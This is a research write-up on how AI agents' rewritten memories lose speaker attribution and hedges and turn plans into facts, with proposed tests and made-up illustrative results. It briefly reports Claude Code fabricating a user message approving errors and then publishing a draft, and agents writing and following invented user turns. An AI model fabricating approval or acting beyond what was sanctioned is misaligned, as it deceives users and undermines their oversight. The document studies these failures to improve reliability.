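| Right value | Wrong value only | A rewrite replaced the original |

One arm involves no rewriting and keeps both messages in the agent's context window. It measures how often the model picks the colleague's price even when it can still read the signed quote. Another arm reverses the order, so that the colleague's mistake comes before the quote. When Wiechert and colleagues reversed the order for people, the misinformation effect disappeared, although they caution that the order itself may have been responsible. If an agent's errors also disappear, the agent may be keeping whichever price it read last, which in the reversed arm is the correct one.

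Based on the human finding on warnings, half of the runs could also include an instruction to record both values whenever a new message disagrees with a stored entry, and to replace the old value only if the message reports a change. This warning can help only while the memory is specific enough for the model to detect a disagreement, so the tester should compare its effect after one earlier rewrite with its effect after ten.

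## Confusing who said what

A memory can preserve a claim but attribute it to the wrong speaker, as when the agent's suggestion of a monthly export was recorded as Dana's request. A lure would not expose this error, because the export was discussed. Testers need to ask separate questions about what was said and who said it.

Agents sometimes confuse who said what even when the conversation is still in their context. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer describes asking the agent for the five worst errors in a draft article. Claude Code found five typos, wrote itself the message "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy", and published the draft. When Dwyer asked about it, the model said Dwyer had written the message. In *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, Young reports that while monitoring training runs, the agent wrote messages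 that began with the user-turn marker and then followed them. Neither anecdote gives an error rate or involves a memory store. But a summary of Dwyer's session could easily record that the user had approved the typos, and nothing in that summary would reveal the error when it was later rewritten.

### How people work out where a memory came from

Psychologists call this kind of judgement source monitoring. In *Source Monitoring*, Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) argued that people base it on the qualities of the remembered experience. Johnson and Mitchell explain in an encyclopedia entry, also titled *Source Monitoring*, that a memory usually has no tag that gives its origin, so people infer the origin from whatever features come to mind. In an example from *Monitoring what is real*, someone who remembers hearing a news story but not seeing it might attribute it to the radio.

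Reality monitoring is the part of source monitoring that separates what a person perceived from what they thought or imagined. For example, it is how people tell whether they took a pill or only thought about taking it. Memories of real events tend to include more sights, sounds, times and places, while memories of imagined events tend to include more of the mental work that produced them. These characteristics overlap, since some dreams are more vivid than some waking events. People usually judge a memory's source quickly, but they can also reason it through. Someone with a vivid memory of Frank at a party may doubt it after recalling that Frank was out of town that week.

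People can remember information after forgetting where it came from. In one experiment that Johnson and Mitchell describe, people heard that a man had dropped a delicate glass pitcher, and often remembered hearing that he had broken it. They had presumably inferred that it broke while listening, and later attributed the inference to the speaker.

*Erroneous memories arising from repeated attempts to remember* (2004) found that people, too, can make more source errors when they repeatedly go over their memories without carefully considering where those memories came from. This happened in free recall as well as on forced tests, so guessing alone did not explain the increase.

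### The cues in a text record

Unlike a human memory, a stored sentence has no sights or sounds, but it can have an explicit label saying who said it. A label such as "Dana said" identifies the speaker as long as it is true and stays attached to the sentence. A transcript labels every turn with its speaker.

Without a label, the reader has to rely on weaker cues. A figure with three decimal places looks like the output of a program, "might" suggests a guess, and a preference probably came from the user. Consolidation tends to remove these cues by rewriting everything in one style. Johnson and Mitchell note that people make more source errors when the sources are more alike, and a tidy summary makes them look alike. The reader is then left with the content and any heading that the software adds, such as "Memories from the user" in LangChain's sample code.

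### Word pairs, supplied or self-generated

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave a human reality-monitoring task to six open models (four versions of Gemma 3, plus Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4). The model either copied the second word of a complete pair or saw only the first word and supplied the second itself. It then judged whether the second word had come from outside or from itself, and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

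The researchers arranged the conversation in three ways. In the first experiment, the model judged each pair right away, either in the same reply or a few turns later in the same short exchange. In the second, it worked through 10 or 20 pairs before the source questions began.

All six models attributed their own words correctly 100% of the time when they judged immediately. But a model that attributed every word to itself would get the same score, so accuracy on the supplied words matters as much. Llama 3.3 70B attributed 94.4% of the supplied words correctly in a single reply and 100% over several turns. Gemma 3 12B got only 47.9% right over several turns, which means it attributed about three-quarters of all the words to itself.

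Some errors began at the copying step, before the source question. When Gemma 3 12B did the whole task in one reply, it wrote a different word from the one it was asked to copy 63.2% of the time. If it then labeled that word as its own, the answer was scored as a mistake, though it was arguably correct.

After the delay, accuracy fell and the advantage switched to the supplied words.

| Second experiment | Supplied words | Self-generated words | Average of the two |
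|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| Feedback after each answer | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |
| Both conditions | 66.4% | 47.6% | 57.0% |

The values in the last column are not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Feedback closed the gap between the two kinds of word without raising overall accuracy. Its effects differed greatly between models. Llama 3.3 70B, already the best at telling the sources apart, improved slightly on the shorter lists, while Gemma 3 12B began to give systematically reversed answers. The odds of copying a supplied word wrongly were 3.7 times as high with feedback as without.

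Confidence did not predict accuracy after the delay. Within a run, right answers received on average 0.001 of a point more confidence than wrong ones. With Llama 3.3 70B on the shorter lists with feedback, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about a third of the time. An agent's confidence about who said something is therefore a poor basis for choosing which memories to check, at least with models like these, which are much less capable than those of late 2026.

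The errors show that some models misattribute words even with the transcript available, which gives a baseline for a test of rewriting. They don't measure accumulated distortion, because the pairs stayed in the conversation by design and no model rewrote a memory. The baseline may also be unreliable, because Ranjan and colleagues left the context length at the default of the software that ran the models. If the longest conversations exceeded that length, the models would not have seen the early pairs.

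### Separating source memory from guessing

The scores above don't separate a model's memory of a source from its guesses. Psychologists have the same problem when they test people. *Remedying the Metamemory Expectancy Illusion in Source Monitoring* points out that even the share of recognised items attributed to the correct source reflects both memory and guessing.

The usual remedy is a multinomial model, which treats each answer as the end of a short chain of steps, each with its own probability. Heck, Arnold and Arnold (2017), in *TreeBUGS*, explain the standard version, which Bayen, Murnane and Erdfelder published in 1996. The test has to include new items as well as items from both sources. For an agent's memory, the simplest form needs four probabilities:

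- D: the agent recognises a stored claim as stored, or a new claim as new
- d: having recognised a stored claim, it also knows the source
- b: not having recognised a claim, it guesses that the claim is stored
- g: not knowing the source, it guesses "user"

If the user made the claim, there are three ways to reach the answer "user":

P("user" | user's claim) = D × d + D × (1 − d) × g + (1 − D) × b × g

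The agent may know the source, recognise the claim but guess the source, or guess both. If the agent made the claim, only the two guessing routes lead to "user":

P("user" | agent's claim) = D × (1 − d) × g + (1 − D) × b × g

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves D × d, where D is the share of old claims the agent calls stored minus the share of new claims it calls stored.

Here is a made-up test with 200 claims of each kind, given after one rewrite and again after ten.

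| Round | True origin | Answers "user" | Answers "agent" | Answers "not stored" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | 146 | 14 | 40 |
| 1 | Agent | 56 | 104 | 40 |
| 1 | New claim | 8 | 2 | 190 |
| 10 | User | 144 | 16 | 40 |
| 10 | Agent | 144 | 16 | 40 |
| 10 | New claim | 9 | 1 | 190 |

In both rounds, the agent says that 80% of the old claims and 5% of the new ones were stored, so D is 0.75. In round 1, it answers "user" for 73% of the user's claims and 28% of its own. Dividing the difference, 0.45, by D gives a d of 0.6. In round 10, it answers "user" equally often for both kinds of claim, so d is 0. The guessing rate g rises from 0.8 to 0.9 between the two rounds.

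The agent has lost all knowledge of who said what and now credits nearly everything to the user. A test that asked only about the user's claims would miss this, because accuracy on those claims falls only from 73% to 72%.

The same subtraction suggests a different interpretation of the reality-monitoring results. That test had no new items, so the calculation has to assume that the models recognised every word (D = 1). Using the averages in the table, d is 0.15 without feedback and 0.13 with it, while the rate of guessing "supplied" falls from 0.72 to 0.50. This suggests that feedback mostly changed the default answer, but the estimate is rough because the averages combine Llama 3.3 70B's good discrimination with Gemma 3 12B's reversed answers.

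The simple version also assumes that D and d are the same for both sources. The full model relaxes this but has eight parameters and only six free response categories, so, as Heck and colleagues explain, researchers must set some parameters equal on theoretical grounds. The multinomial model also treats every wrong attribution as a failed memory followed by a guess, but an agent can read a false label in its store and report it faithfully. Researchers can tell these two cases apart only by checking the stored text.

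### A test with four sources

Agents can confuse more than two sources. A test could place the same claim in the history as a user's statement, an agent's inference, a tool's output or a third party's report. The claim has to be believable coming from any of the four.

| Origin | How "the nightly backup takes 50 minutes" enters the history |
|---|---|
| User statement | The user tells the agent |
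| Agent inference | The agent concludes it from the time when other jobs resume |
| Tool output | A monitoring command prints the duration |
| Third-party report | The user pastes a colleague's message that gives the figure |

With 100 such claims and five histories, each claim can come from each source once and be absent once. Every history then contains 20 claims from each source and leaves out 20, which serve as new items. Without this rotation, an agent could guess a claim's source from its content. For example, if the tool always supplied the durations and the user always supplied the preferences, the agent could score well with no record of the source.

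All four versions should sound equally certain. Otherwise the agent could recognise its own inferences by their hedges. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) also found that agents respond more to confident wording than to where a claim came from.

The agent then rewrites its memory *k* times, and the tester examines it after 1, 5, 10 and 20 rounds. In fresh sessions, the tester first asks the agent whether the memory contains a claim. If the agent answers yes, it then names the source or says that the memory does not give one. If it says the memory gives no source, the tester asks for a best guess. The answer before the guess shows whether the agent acknowledges that the source is missing. The guess shows which source the agent assumes by default and supplies the forced choice that the multinomial model needs. The model can be extended beyond two sources, and *Source memory for advertisements*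 uses a version with three.

The tester also scores the stored text directly. Suppose 60 of the 80 planted claims are intact after ten rounds, and 21 of these still have the right origin, 33 have none and 6 have a wrong one. Then 75% of the claims have survived, but only 35% of those still have the right origin. The tester needs to count missing and wrong origins separately, because an agent can notice that an origin is missing but has no reason to question a wrong one.

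A table comparing each memory's true source with its recorded source shows which sources are mistaken for which. An agent that records its own inference as a user's statement gives a guess the authority of an instruction, while an agent that records a user's statement as an inference usually just asks an unnecessary question. Confusing the user with a colleague is a smaller error than confusing either with a program. *Emotional valence boosts partial and specific source memory* makes this distinction in people, using a multinomial model that separately estimates memory for a source's category and memory for the specific source.

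Raye and Johnson (1980), in *Reality monitoring vs discriminating between external sources of memories*, found that people told their own contributions from someone else's more easily than they told two other sources apart. The researchers took this as a sign that self-generated memories differ in kind from memories of what others said. An agent reading a uniform summary may lack this advantage, and would then confuse its own statements with the user's about as often as it confuses the user's with a colleague's.

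The comparison arms from the earlier chain experiments apply here, including the one-pass summary of equal length and the raw-record control. Another arm should instruct the model to keep the source of each claim whenever it rewrites. People made more source errors when they revisited memories without considering the source, and this arm tests whether attending to the source helps an agent. Recording sources takes up words, so the tester should check whether content survival falls.

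### Storing the source as a label

Developers can also store a memory's source in a separate field instead of in the prose. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, recommends that every memory record its type of source, the time, the agent that wrote it, the supporting evidence, the operation that produced it and its later changes. If only the wording is kept, a later check cannot establish what the claim was based on. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that when such information disappears, the claim stays readable, but the agent can no longer distinguish a model's inference from an authorised policy and may give the claim more authority than its origin warrants.

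Source labels are most at risk when an agent merges memory entries. *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls provenance, the record of where something came from, "usually the first casualty of consolidation". If an entry combines several sources but has only one label, part of its content is misattributed. Listing every contributor avoids the false label but soon conveys little. If three-quarters of the claims come from the user and each merge combines four at random, 68% of the merged entries will contain something from another source. After those entries are merged four at a time, the figure will be 99%. Each claim therefore needs its own label.

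Ordinary software faults can also destroy labels. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports two from a deployed memory system. One version rebuilt the information attached to each merged guideline from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped everything else, including the count of records that supported the guideline. Another version counted a record twice whenever the model repeated that record's number within a merge. The developers now test that consolidation preserves support, report the totals before and after, and carry over word for word any lesson the model leaves out. The totals can match even if two labels have swapped places, so a tester should also follow individual claims.

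Two systems from 2026 keep links to the original words. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents MemIR, which stores verbatim passages, search cues such as names and times, and claims that a model writes from them. Every claim must point to at least one passage, and only claims can count as facts. A passage or name found in a search reaches the answering model only through a claim linked to it.

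On the 100,000-token version of BEAM, MemIR averaged 48.3, compared with 40.7 for the next best system. It scored 32.3 against 20.6 on resolving contradictions. On declining to answer when the history did not contain the answer, it scored 37.5 against 25.0, though that difference is about five questions out of 40. On LoCoMo questions that combine several facts, it scored below some competitors.

These scores measure answers and do not test attribution. MemIR has types that separate evidence from what a model derived from it, but it has none for user, agent or tool, so it records the speaker only if the passage includes it. A link to a passage also doesn't guarantee that the passage supports the claim, as Liu and Zhao's audit of cited memories showed. Jin and colleagues tested versions with whole components removed, such as the claims or the cues, but none of these tests isolates the effect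 of the links.

*Eywa* (Joshi, 2026) describes a system that does record the speaker. It stores the original turns with their role and time, never rewrites them, and links each accepted fact to the turn it came from. A program accepts a fact only if its wording overlaps with the source, its dates, amounts and similar values match, its subject appears in the passage or is already known, and it keeps any negation or uncertainty. In one audit, these checks rejected 11 of 132 candidate facts.

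None of the checks directly compares the speaker in the fact with the speaker in the record. If the agent said that a monthly export might save work, the candidate fact "Dana wants a monthly export" would share its main words with the source, have a known subject and contain no date or amount, so it would fail only if the program detected the missing "might". A check comparing the stored role with the person named in the fact would be easy to add.

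Eywa answered 88.2% of the questions correctly on LongMemEval-S, the shorter version of the LongMemEval benchmark. It correctly answered all 70 questions about things the user had said in a single session, but only 73.2% of the 56 about things the assistant had said. This may be because its procedure for capturing evidence centres on the user's turns. These questions test content too, so they do not show whether Eywa would credit an assistant's remark to the user. Joshi did not test the system with parts removed, so the contribution of the evidence links is unknown.

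Links to the original are useful only if something opens them. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined tasks that an agent solved in all three runs without memory but failed with it. A model judge traced 52% of these failures to a memory item that the agent had followed. In one case, the item was a wrong rule contradicted by the run it came from, so checking that run could have caught the error. The section on copied errors covers whether a label of origin alone changes how an agent uses its own notes.

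Keeping the originals conflicts with a user's request that an agent forget something. *Always-On Agents* describes this conflict as unresolved, since nobody can delete from a record that nobody can alter. Eywa allows a user's evidence to be deleted, but Joshi had not yet tested whether this also removes the copies in indexes, logs and backups. Source links at least make it possible to find the claims derived from that evidence. Without them, deleting Dana's message would leave behind every summary that included information from it.

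## Plans, guesses and rumours stored as facts

A memory can have the right event and speaker but be wrong about whether the event has happened. In one conversation that Liu and Zhao audited, Sharon Brown aspires to establish a sports academy, but in the stored memory she is actively building one. The conversation also describes her social network as generally supportive, which is stored as support for the academy. An agent that relied on this entry might ask her how work on the academy is going.

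Errors like this are easy to miss because the memory keeps the right topic. A search for "academy" finds the entry, and most of its words match the conversation. But the entry misstates whether something was planned, suspected, reported or done, or gets the timing wrong. Two more unedited memories from the same audit show how small the change in wording can be.

| In the conversation | In the memory | What changed |
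|---|---|---|
| A man has swapped his car's engine and is now learning about body modifications | He is transforming the car with engine swaps and body modifications | An interest became work on the car |
| Calvin will continue his collaboration with the musician Frank Ocean | Calvin is excited about his new collaboration with Frank Ocean | Something continuing became something new |

One likely cause is the wording of the extraction prompt. The default prompt in *Manufactured Confidence* is a request for "durable facts" in short statements that a later agent can rely on. A hope doesn't fit that description well, so the model has to leave it out, keep it as a hope or state it as a fact. "Hopes to" and "probably" are also easy words to cut when space is short.

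Dates can shift in a similar way. Mem0 and LangMem both processed a remark that a colleague called Alice "made admin last Friday". Mem0 stored that her promotion happened around 19 June 2026, while LangMem stored that it happened "last week". LangMem's version loses the day, and after a week it becomes misleading even if no model edits it again, unless the agent can see when it was written.

### Imagining an event and coming to believe in it

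Imagining an event can also make people more confident that it happened, an effect known as imagination inflation. Garry and colleagues introduced the standard experiment in 1996. They asked 38 students to rate how likely it was that each of 40 events had happened to them in childhood, from 1 (definitely did not happen) to 8 (definitely did). Two weeks later, the students imagined four of eight target events, such as breaking a window with a hand. The experimenters then pretended to have lost the original forms and asked the students to fill them in again.

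Brewin and Andrews (2016), in *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, report on events that had first seemed unlikely to students (a rating of 1 to 4). Ratings rose for 34% of the events the students had imagined and 25% of the others. Few students became certain, with ratings jumping to 8 for 6 of 112 imagined events and 2 of 119 others.

Critics objected that this might be regression to the mean. Ratings vary partly by chance, so an event that gets an unusually low rating one week will tend to get a higher one later, whether or not anyone imagines it. In one later experiment, ratings rose for events that had seemed unlikely and fell for events that had seemed likely, as this explanation predicts. But the events that students did not imagine also started low and should have risen just as much from regression, so the evidence that imagining has an effect is the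 difference between the imagined and unimagined events. In nine sets of results with a significant effect, Brewin and Andrews found that ratings of unimagined events rose in five and fell in four. They concluded that regression was unlikely to have contributed much.

The effect seems small. Of 17 valid tests in their review, 11 showed a significant difference. Only a minority of participants changed their ratings. Imagining an event usually added a point or less to its average rating, which stayed in the lower half of the scale. Dudek and Polczyk (2025), in *Memory distrust and imagination inflation*, found a similar effect with 279 participants. Confidence rose by 0.74 points for imagined events and 0.18 points for the others.

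In *Imagination inflation for action events*, Goff and Roediger had people imagine simple actions, such as breaking a toothpick, one, three or five times. They found that repeated imagining led people to falsely remember performing the actions. For childhood events, however, the three studies in Brewin and Andrews's review that varied the number of imaginings found no significant inflation.

The usual explanation is a failure of source monitoring, in which a person mistakes something they imagined for a memory of the event. The error is more abrupt in an agent, since a single rewrite can turn "plans to" into "did", whereas people's ratings usually rise by a point or less on average. A person may also remember having imagined the event, but an agent that reads "is building an academy" has no trace of the earlier wording.

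### Timing and event status over four rounds

Liu and Zhao followed naturally written memories through repeated extraction and consolidation. They tracked timing errors, which change when an event is said to occur, and status errors, which change whether it is said to be planned, uncertain or realised.

| Model that wrote the memories | Error | At extraction | By round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Timing | 8.4% | 69.7% |
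| Gemma | Event status | 15.8% | 78.1% |
| Qwen | Timing | 7.0% | 91.1% |
| Qwen | Event status | 12.0% | 92.6% |

These increases are very large, but Liu and Zhao call them descriptive because the rounds also differed in the set of memories, the settings of the model that wrote them, and the number of passages each memory cited.

The breadth of the citations could matter a great deal, since an entry with more parts has more chances to be wrong. If each part had a 15.8% chance of having the wrong status from the start and consolidation merged nine parts into one entry, 79% of entries would contain an error, which would match Gemma's figure for round 4. Matching Qwen's figure would take about 20 parts per entry, so merging alone is a less convincing explanation there. In either case, most of the entries the agent reads contain a status error. It is still unknown how much of the damage came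 from repeatedly rewording claims.

Liu and Zhao ran a controlled test of how distorted memories affect answers, using 39 pairs of correct and distorted memories. They gave a model the correct memory, the distorted one or neither, and kept the memory's position and the surrounding context the same. One question had an answer that the distortion changed, and another could be answered only from that memory.

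The distorted memory raised the failure rate on the first question by 93.0 percentage points for Gemma, 83.8 for Qwen and 92.2 for Llama, compared with the correct memory. Removing the memory raised the failure rate on the second question by 99.5, 92.8 and 94.9 points, respectively. These effects are so large partly because the experiment gave the models no other source for the answer.

Missing and distorted memories also have different consequences. Liu and Zhao used a model's results only if it recognised a missing memory as missing at least 80% of the time. Models without the memory therefore usually admitted that they had no record, which a user can act on, whereas models with a distorted memory gave a wrong answer. In a 35-item test where memories reached the model through an ordinary search instead, invalid ones led to misinformation in 100% of cases for Gemma and 96.2% for Qwen.

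The distortions in the controlled test included crediting a statement to the wrong person and inventing a connection between facts. The results show that models rely on what is stated in a memory, but they do not isolate the effect of dropping a qualifier such as "probably".

### A promotion that was later reversed

*Manufactured Confidence* (June 2026) looks more closely at certainty, using an agent that controls access to files. Each employee has viewer, editor, admin or owner clearance. The agent can grant each request, deny it or refer it to a person.

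In the most realistic case, someone mentions early in a conversation that Alice has become an admin, and the talk moves on to other things. Alice later becomes a viewer again. Mem0 and LangMem each processed four such conversations, and an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used the resulting memory to decide four requests per conversation.

When the conversation mentioned that Alice had lost the promotion, Mem0 and LangMem both recorded the change, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the change happened outside the conversation, both products kept an unqualified statement that Alice had been promoted and was handling deployments. The agent then wrongly granted every request above her real clearance, which was 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

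The paper describes this as a hedged remark turning into a confident fact. But its sample remarks, such as "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday", are casual but not uncertain. In Alice's case, the error is mainly that the information is out of date, since the original conversation also says she is an admin.

A smaller experiment with Zep, a service that stores memories as a graph of dated facts, gives cleaner evidence that rewriting removes hedges. In tests with 12 invented people, Zep never stored "probably an admin" as a plain fact. It stored the claim as a plain fact in 11 of 12 cases when the message said "rumor has it", and in all 12 when the message attributed the claim to someone. Zep also kept the original message, including the doubt, but an agent that retrieved only the extracted fact would not see it.

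### Which words make an agent hesitate

Losing a hedge matters only if the hedge would have changed what the agent did. *Manufactured Confidence* tested this by putting different versions of the same false claim directly in the prompt, without any memory product. The claim was about the role of a user named Alice, who was really a viewer. The table shows how often each model wrongly granted her requests.

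| Wording of the claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "reportedly" an admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| "probably" an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "rumor has it" that she is an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Recorded as an admin but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

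The mix of requests sets the ceiling at 81%. With the flat wording, every model granted everything that an admin could have.

"Reportedly" made almost no difference, although a careful reader would take it as a sign that the speaker had not checked. The models' written reasons suggest that the cause differed between models. In the grants that the researcher examined, Llama and GPT-4o mini never discussed the doubt. Sonnet raised it in 18 of 19, noting for instance that the clearance came from memory instead of a verified source, but still granted the request.

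Naming a source had little effect on most models. Adding "a user states" to the flat claim left the rate at 79% or 81% for four models but lowered it to 47% for Haiku. Attributing the claim to the official system of record changed nothing. The source labels discussed in the previous section may therefore not make an agent more careful with a claim, even when the labels are correct.

A general tendency to grant requests does not explain the results. When Alice was an admin but the memory flatly recorded her as only a viewer, all three models tested denied her legitimate requests every time. When the memory recorded her as "probably" only a viewer, Sonnet and Llama referred the requests to a person, while GPT-4o mini still denied them.

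The effect of a hedge also depends on the task. In a second test, an agent approved expenses using an inflated figure for the remaining budget. Sonnet wrongly approved 38% of requests when the figure was stated flatly and 33% when it was preceded by "probably around", even though "probably" had stopped every wrong grant in the access test. Haiku's rate fell from 38% to 5%. Testers therefore can't assume that a model's response to hedges on one task carries over to others.

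More capable models may handle expressions of doubt better. Across three wordings that signalled hearsay, including "reportedly", GPT-5.4 wrongly granted 5% of requests, compared with 27% to 54% for the other models. The scenarios were all constructed, with only a few dozen requests per wording and mostly the same fictional employee. They show which words can change a decision, but not how often such errors happen in real use. Each test also involved at most one pass of extraction, so none of them measures how distortion accumulates over repeated rewrites.

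### Labels, second sources and better extraction

One safeguard is to leave the stored sentence unchanged and add a note that nobody has verified it. *Manufactured Confidence* tested such a label on wrong entries, where it should have stopped the agent from granting access, and on correct entries, where the agent should still have made a decision.

| Model | Wrong grants, no label | Wrong grants, "unverified" label | Correct entries needlessly referred because of the label |
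|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 71% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 77% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 77% | 0% |

The label made little or no difference for three of the models. Where it helped, it also made the agent refer many requests it could have decided correctly. A stronger instruction not to trust the entry stopped every wrong grant, but only because the agents then referred every request, including those based on correct entries.

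According to the paper, the model can ignore a label placed beside a confident sentence because the sentence itself is unchanged. The paper recommends making the claim itself tentative. That fits the low rates for "probably", although "recorded but never verified" also worked well in the wording comparison and is close in meaning to the label that failed. Small differences in phrasing evidently matter, so a developer would have to test the exact words.

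Rewording the extraction prompt reduced wrong grants based on hearsay from 45% to 10% and raised referrals from 35% to 70%. The new wording instructed the model to keep any hedge or attribution and never to turn a tentative claim into a settled one. Statements that were originally confident stayed confident, and the agent still acted on them. It is unknown whether the hedges would survive ten further rewrites.

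Keeping the original wording protects only agents that respond to it. In a related comparison, one store kept a casual remark about Alice's promotion word for word. With that store, Sonnet wrongly granted no requests, but the other four models granted as many requests as they had with the rewritten remark.

Letting agents also look Alice up in a staff directory was more effective. All three models tested then made every decision correctly without referring any, even when the memory was a flat statement and nothing warned them about it. The directory in this experiment was always right, and a real one might not be. Still, the result suggests that an agent should check the current state of things before any decision where a mistake would be serious, even if its memory is worded as certain.

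### A test that crosses event status with rewriting

A test of accumulation needs to hold constant what varied in Liu and Zhao's data. A tester could write 80 everyday work events and put each into a history in one of four forms, always in the user's words.

| Status | How the event enters the history |
|---|---|
| Planned | "We're moving the Leeds office to the new payroll system on 2 June." |
| Uncertain | "I think the Leeds office probably moved to the new payroll system on 2 June." |
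| Reported | "I've heard that the Leeds office moved to the new payroll system on 2 June." |
| Completed | "I moved the Leeds office to the new payroll system on 2 June." |

As in the test of sources, the forms rotate between histories. Four histories are enough for every event to take each form once, with 20 events of each kind per history. Half of the dates should be relative, such as "next Friday", to test whether the model converts them correctly.

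The agent then rewrites its memory, and the tester scores the memory after 1, 5, 10 and 20 rounds with the model, prompt and length limit unchanged. In the main arm, each event keeps its own entry, so merging can't inflate the error rate. In a second arm, the agent can merge entries, but the tester still scores each event separately. The test also needs the one-pass summary and the raw-record control from the earlier chain experiments, and an arm where the model is instructed to preserve hedges.

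Scoring has to cover changes in both directions. A model told to preserve hedges might add "probably" to everything and still get a perfect score on a test that counts only lost hedges. Here is a made-up result after ten rounds, with 80 events of each kind.

| True status | Stored as planned | Stored as uncertain | Stored as reported | Stored as completed | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 38 | 2 | 0 | 24 | 16 |
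| Uncertain | 0 | 30 | 2 | 32 | 16 |
| Reported | 0 | 4 | 12 | 48 | 16 |
| Completed | 2 | 2 | 0 | 68 | 8 |

Of the 192 planned, uncertain and reported events still in the memory, 104 are now stored as completed facts, an upgrade rate of 54%. Of the 72 completed events that remain, 4 are now stored as plans or guesses, a downgrade rate of 6%. The upgrade rate ranges from 38% for plans to 75% for reports.

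Dates need a separate score because a rewritten memory can still present a plan as a plan but lose the exact date. The tester can record whether each date is exact, vaguer, wrong, or relative to an unknown date.

Plans raise a further difficulty once their dates have passed. By August, it may be reasonable to suspect that a move planned for 2 June has taken place, but the memory should still say that the user planned the move for 2 June and that the history does not record the outcome. A second version of the test could include later messages that confirm some of the plans. The memory should then mark only those plans as "completed", which would distinguish proper updating from drift.

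The regression problem in the human experiments could reappear here. Suppose a tester has a model judge rate how certain each entry sounds, selects the entries with the lowest ratings and has the judge rate them again after more rounds. Their average rating would tend to rise even if the text never changed, because some of the low ratings were due to chance. Taking each event's status from the history avoids this. Having the judge rate some unchanged entries twice would show how much its ratings vary for the same text.

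A classifier trained on text embeddings may be a cheaper way to screen for lost hedges. Embedding similarity barely changes when a hedge is dropped, but *Manufactured Confidence* found that a simple classifier trained on the embeddings themselves separated hedged claims from confident ones perfectly, even for names it had not seen. The claims were all of one kind, in a handful of wordings, so a tester would need to train and check the classifier on more varied entries.

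### Checking whether the hedge changes the decision

The last step is to give the agent a task in which the right action depends on the event's status. In the payroll example, the user asks the agent to delete the Leeds data from the old system. The agent should delete the data if the move is complete, but if the move is only planned, uncertain or reported, it should check first.

For each tentative event, the tester runs the task in two fresh sessions. The memory is the same in both, except that one version keeps the hedge and the other states the event as a completed fact. The effect of the hedge is:

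H = P(agent acts | flat statement) − P(agent acts | hedge kept)

Rewriting raises the rate of wrong actions by about *u* × H, where *u* is the upgrade rate. If an agent acts on 90% of flat statements, 15% of those with "probably" and 85% of those with "reportedly", H is 75 points for "probably" and 5 points for "reportedly". With the upgrade rates in the made-up table, rewriting then raises the rate of wrong actions by about 38 points for uncertain events and about 4 points for reported ones.

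The reported events would still be more dangerous, because the agent acts on most of them even when the memory is perfectly faithful. Better rewriting could not fix that, so the developer would need to state the doubt more plainly in the memory or make the agent check the old and new systems before it deletes anything. Running the same task with completed events shows the drawback of such caution, since an agent that always checks would avoid every wrong deletion but also delay every correct one.

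## Lessons that stop working after repeated revision

Agents store advice on how to do their work as well as facts about people and events. After a task, a model reads the trajectory, the log of the agent's actions and their results, and writes a lesson. One lesson from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, is that an agent can cool an object by using the "cool" command while holding it at the fridge, without putting it inside. As the agent finishes more tasks, the model adds, merges and rewrites lessons. The agent reads the collection, often called a playbook, before each new task.

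### Why a lesson needs a second measure

A lesson is meant to apply beyond the episodes it came from, so checking it against those episodes is not enough to show that it is sound. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps by writing code. Agents end every AppWorld task with the same command, and one stored rule was to always include a non-empty answer in it. This is right for tasks that ask a question, so the rule would pass a check against episodes of that kind. But many tasks expect no answer, and on those Qwen3.8-27B gave one 69.0% of the time with rules like this in its prompt, compared with 37.5% without them.

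The model that reviewed the lessons had tagged this rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. It had evidence that the agent had followed the rule, but not of how the same task would have gone without it.

A tester therefore has to run the same tasks with and without the memory. If V is the average success rate, then:

benefit after round *k* = V(memory after *k* rounds) − V(no memory)

A control that gives the agent the raw records adds a second comparison, because an agent can perform better with a rewritten memory than with none even when that memory has lost most of the useful information in the original episodes.

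Checking a lesson against the record still helps to explain why it fails. In one run on grid puzzles, GPT-5.4 stored detailed instructions for straightening "glyph-like objects", although no puzzle in the run involved anything like that. The idea came from a fragment of code that recurred in failed attempts. A success rate alone would not have shown that the lesson was a confabulation.

### The same trajectories, consolidated once or many times

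*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* is the fullest study of this problem. Zhang and colleagues tested several published ways of turning trajectories into lessons on ALFWorld, AppWorld, WebShop (a simulated online shop) and ScienceWorld (a set of simulated science experiments). In the one-pass condition, the model consolidated all the trajectories at once. In the streamed condition, it received them in batches and updated its memory after each batch, as a working agent would.

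On ALFWorld, the streamed memories scored 17 to 38 points below the one-pass memories built from the same trajectories. On ScienceWorld, scores peaked after about 20 updates and then declined until the test ended at 100 updates, sometimes falling below the score without memory. On WebShop, Agent Workflow Memory reached a success rate of 0.64 with 8 examples but only 0.20 with 128, no better than having no memory.

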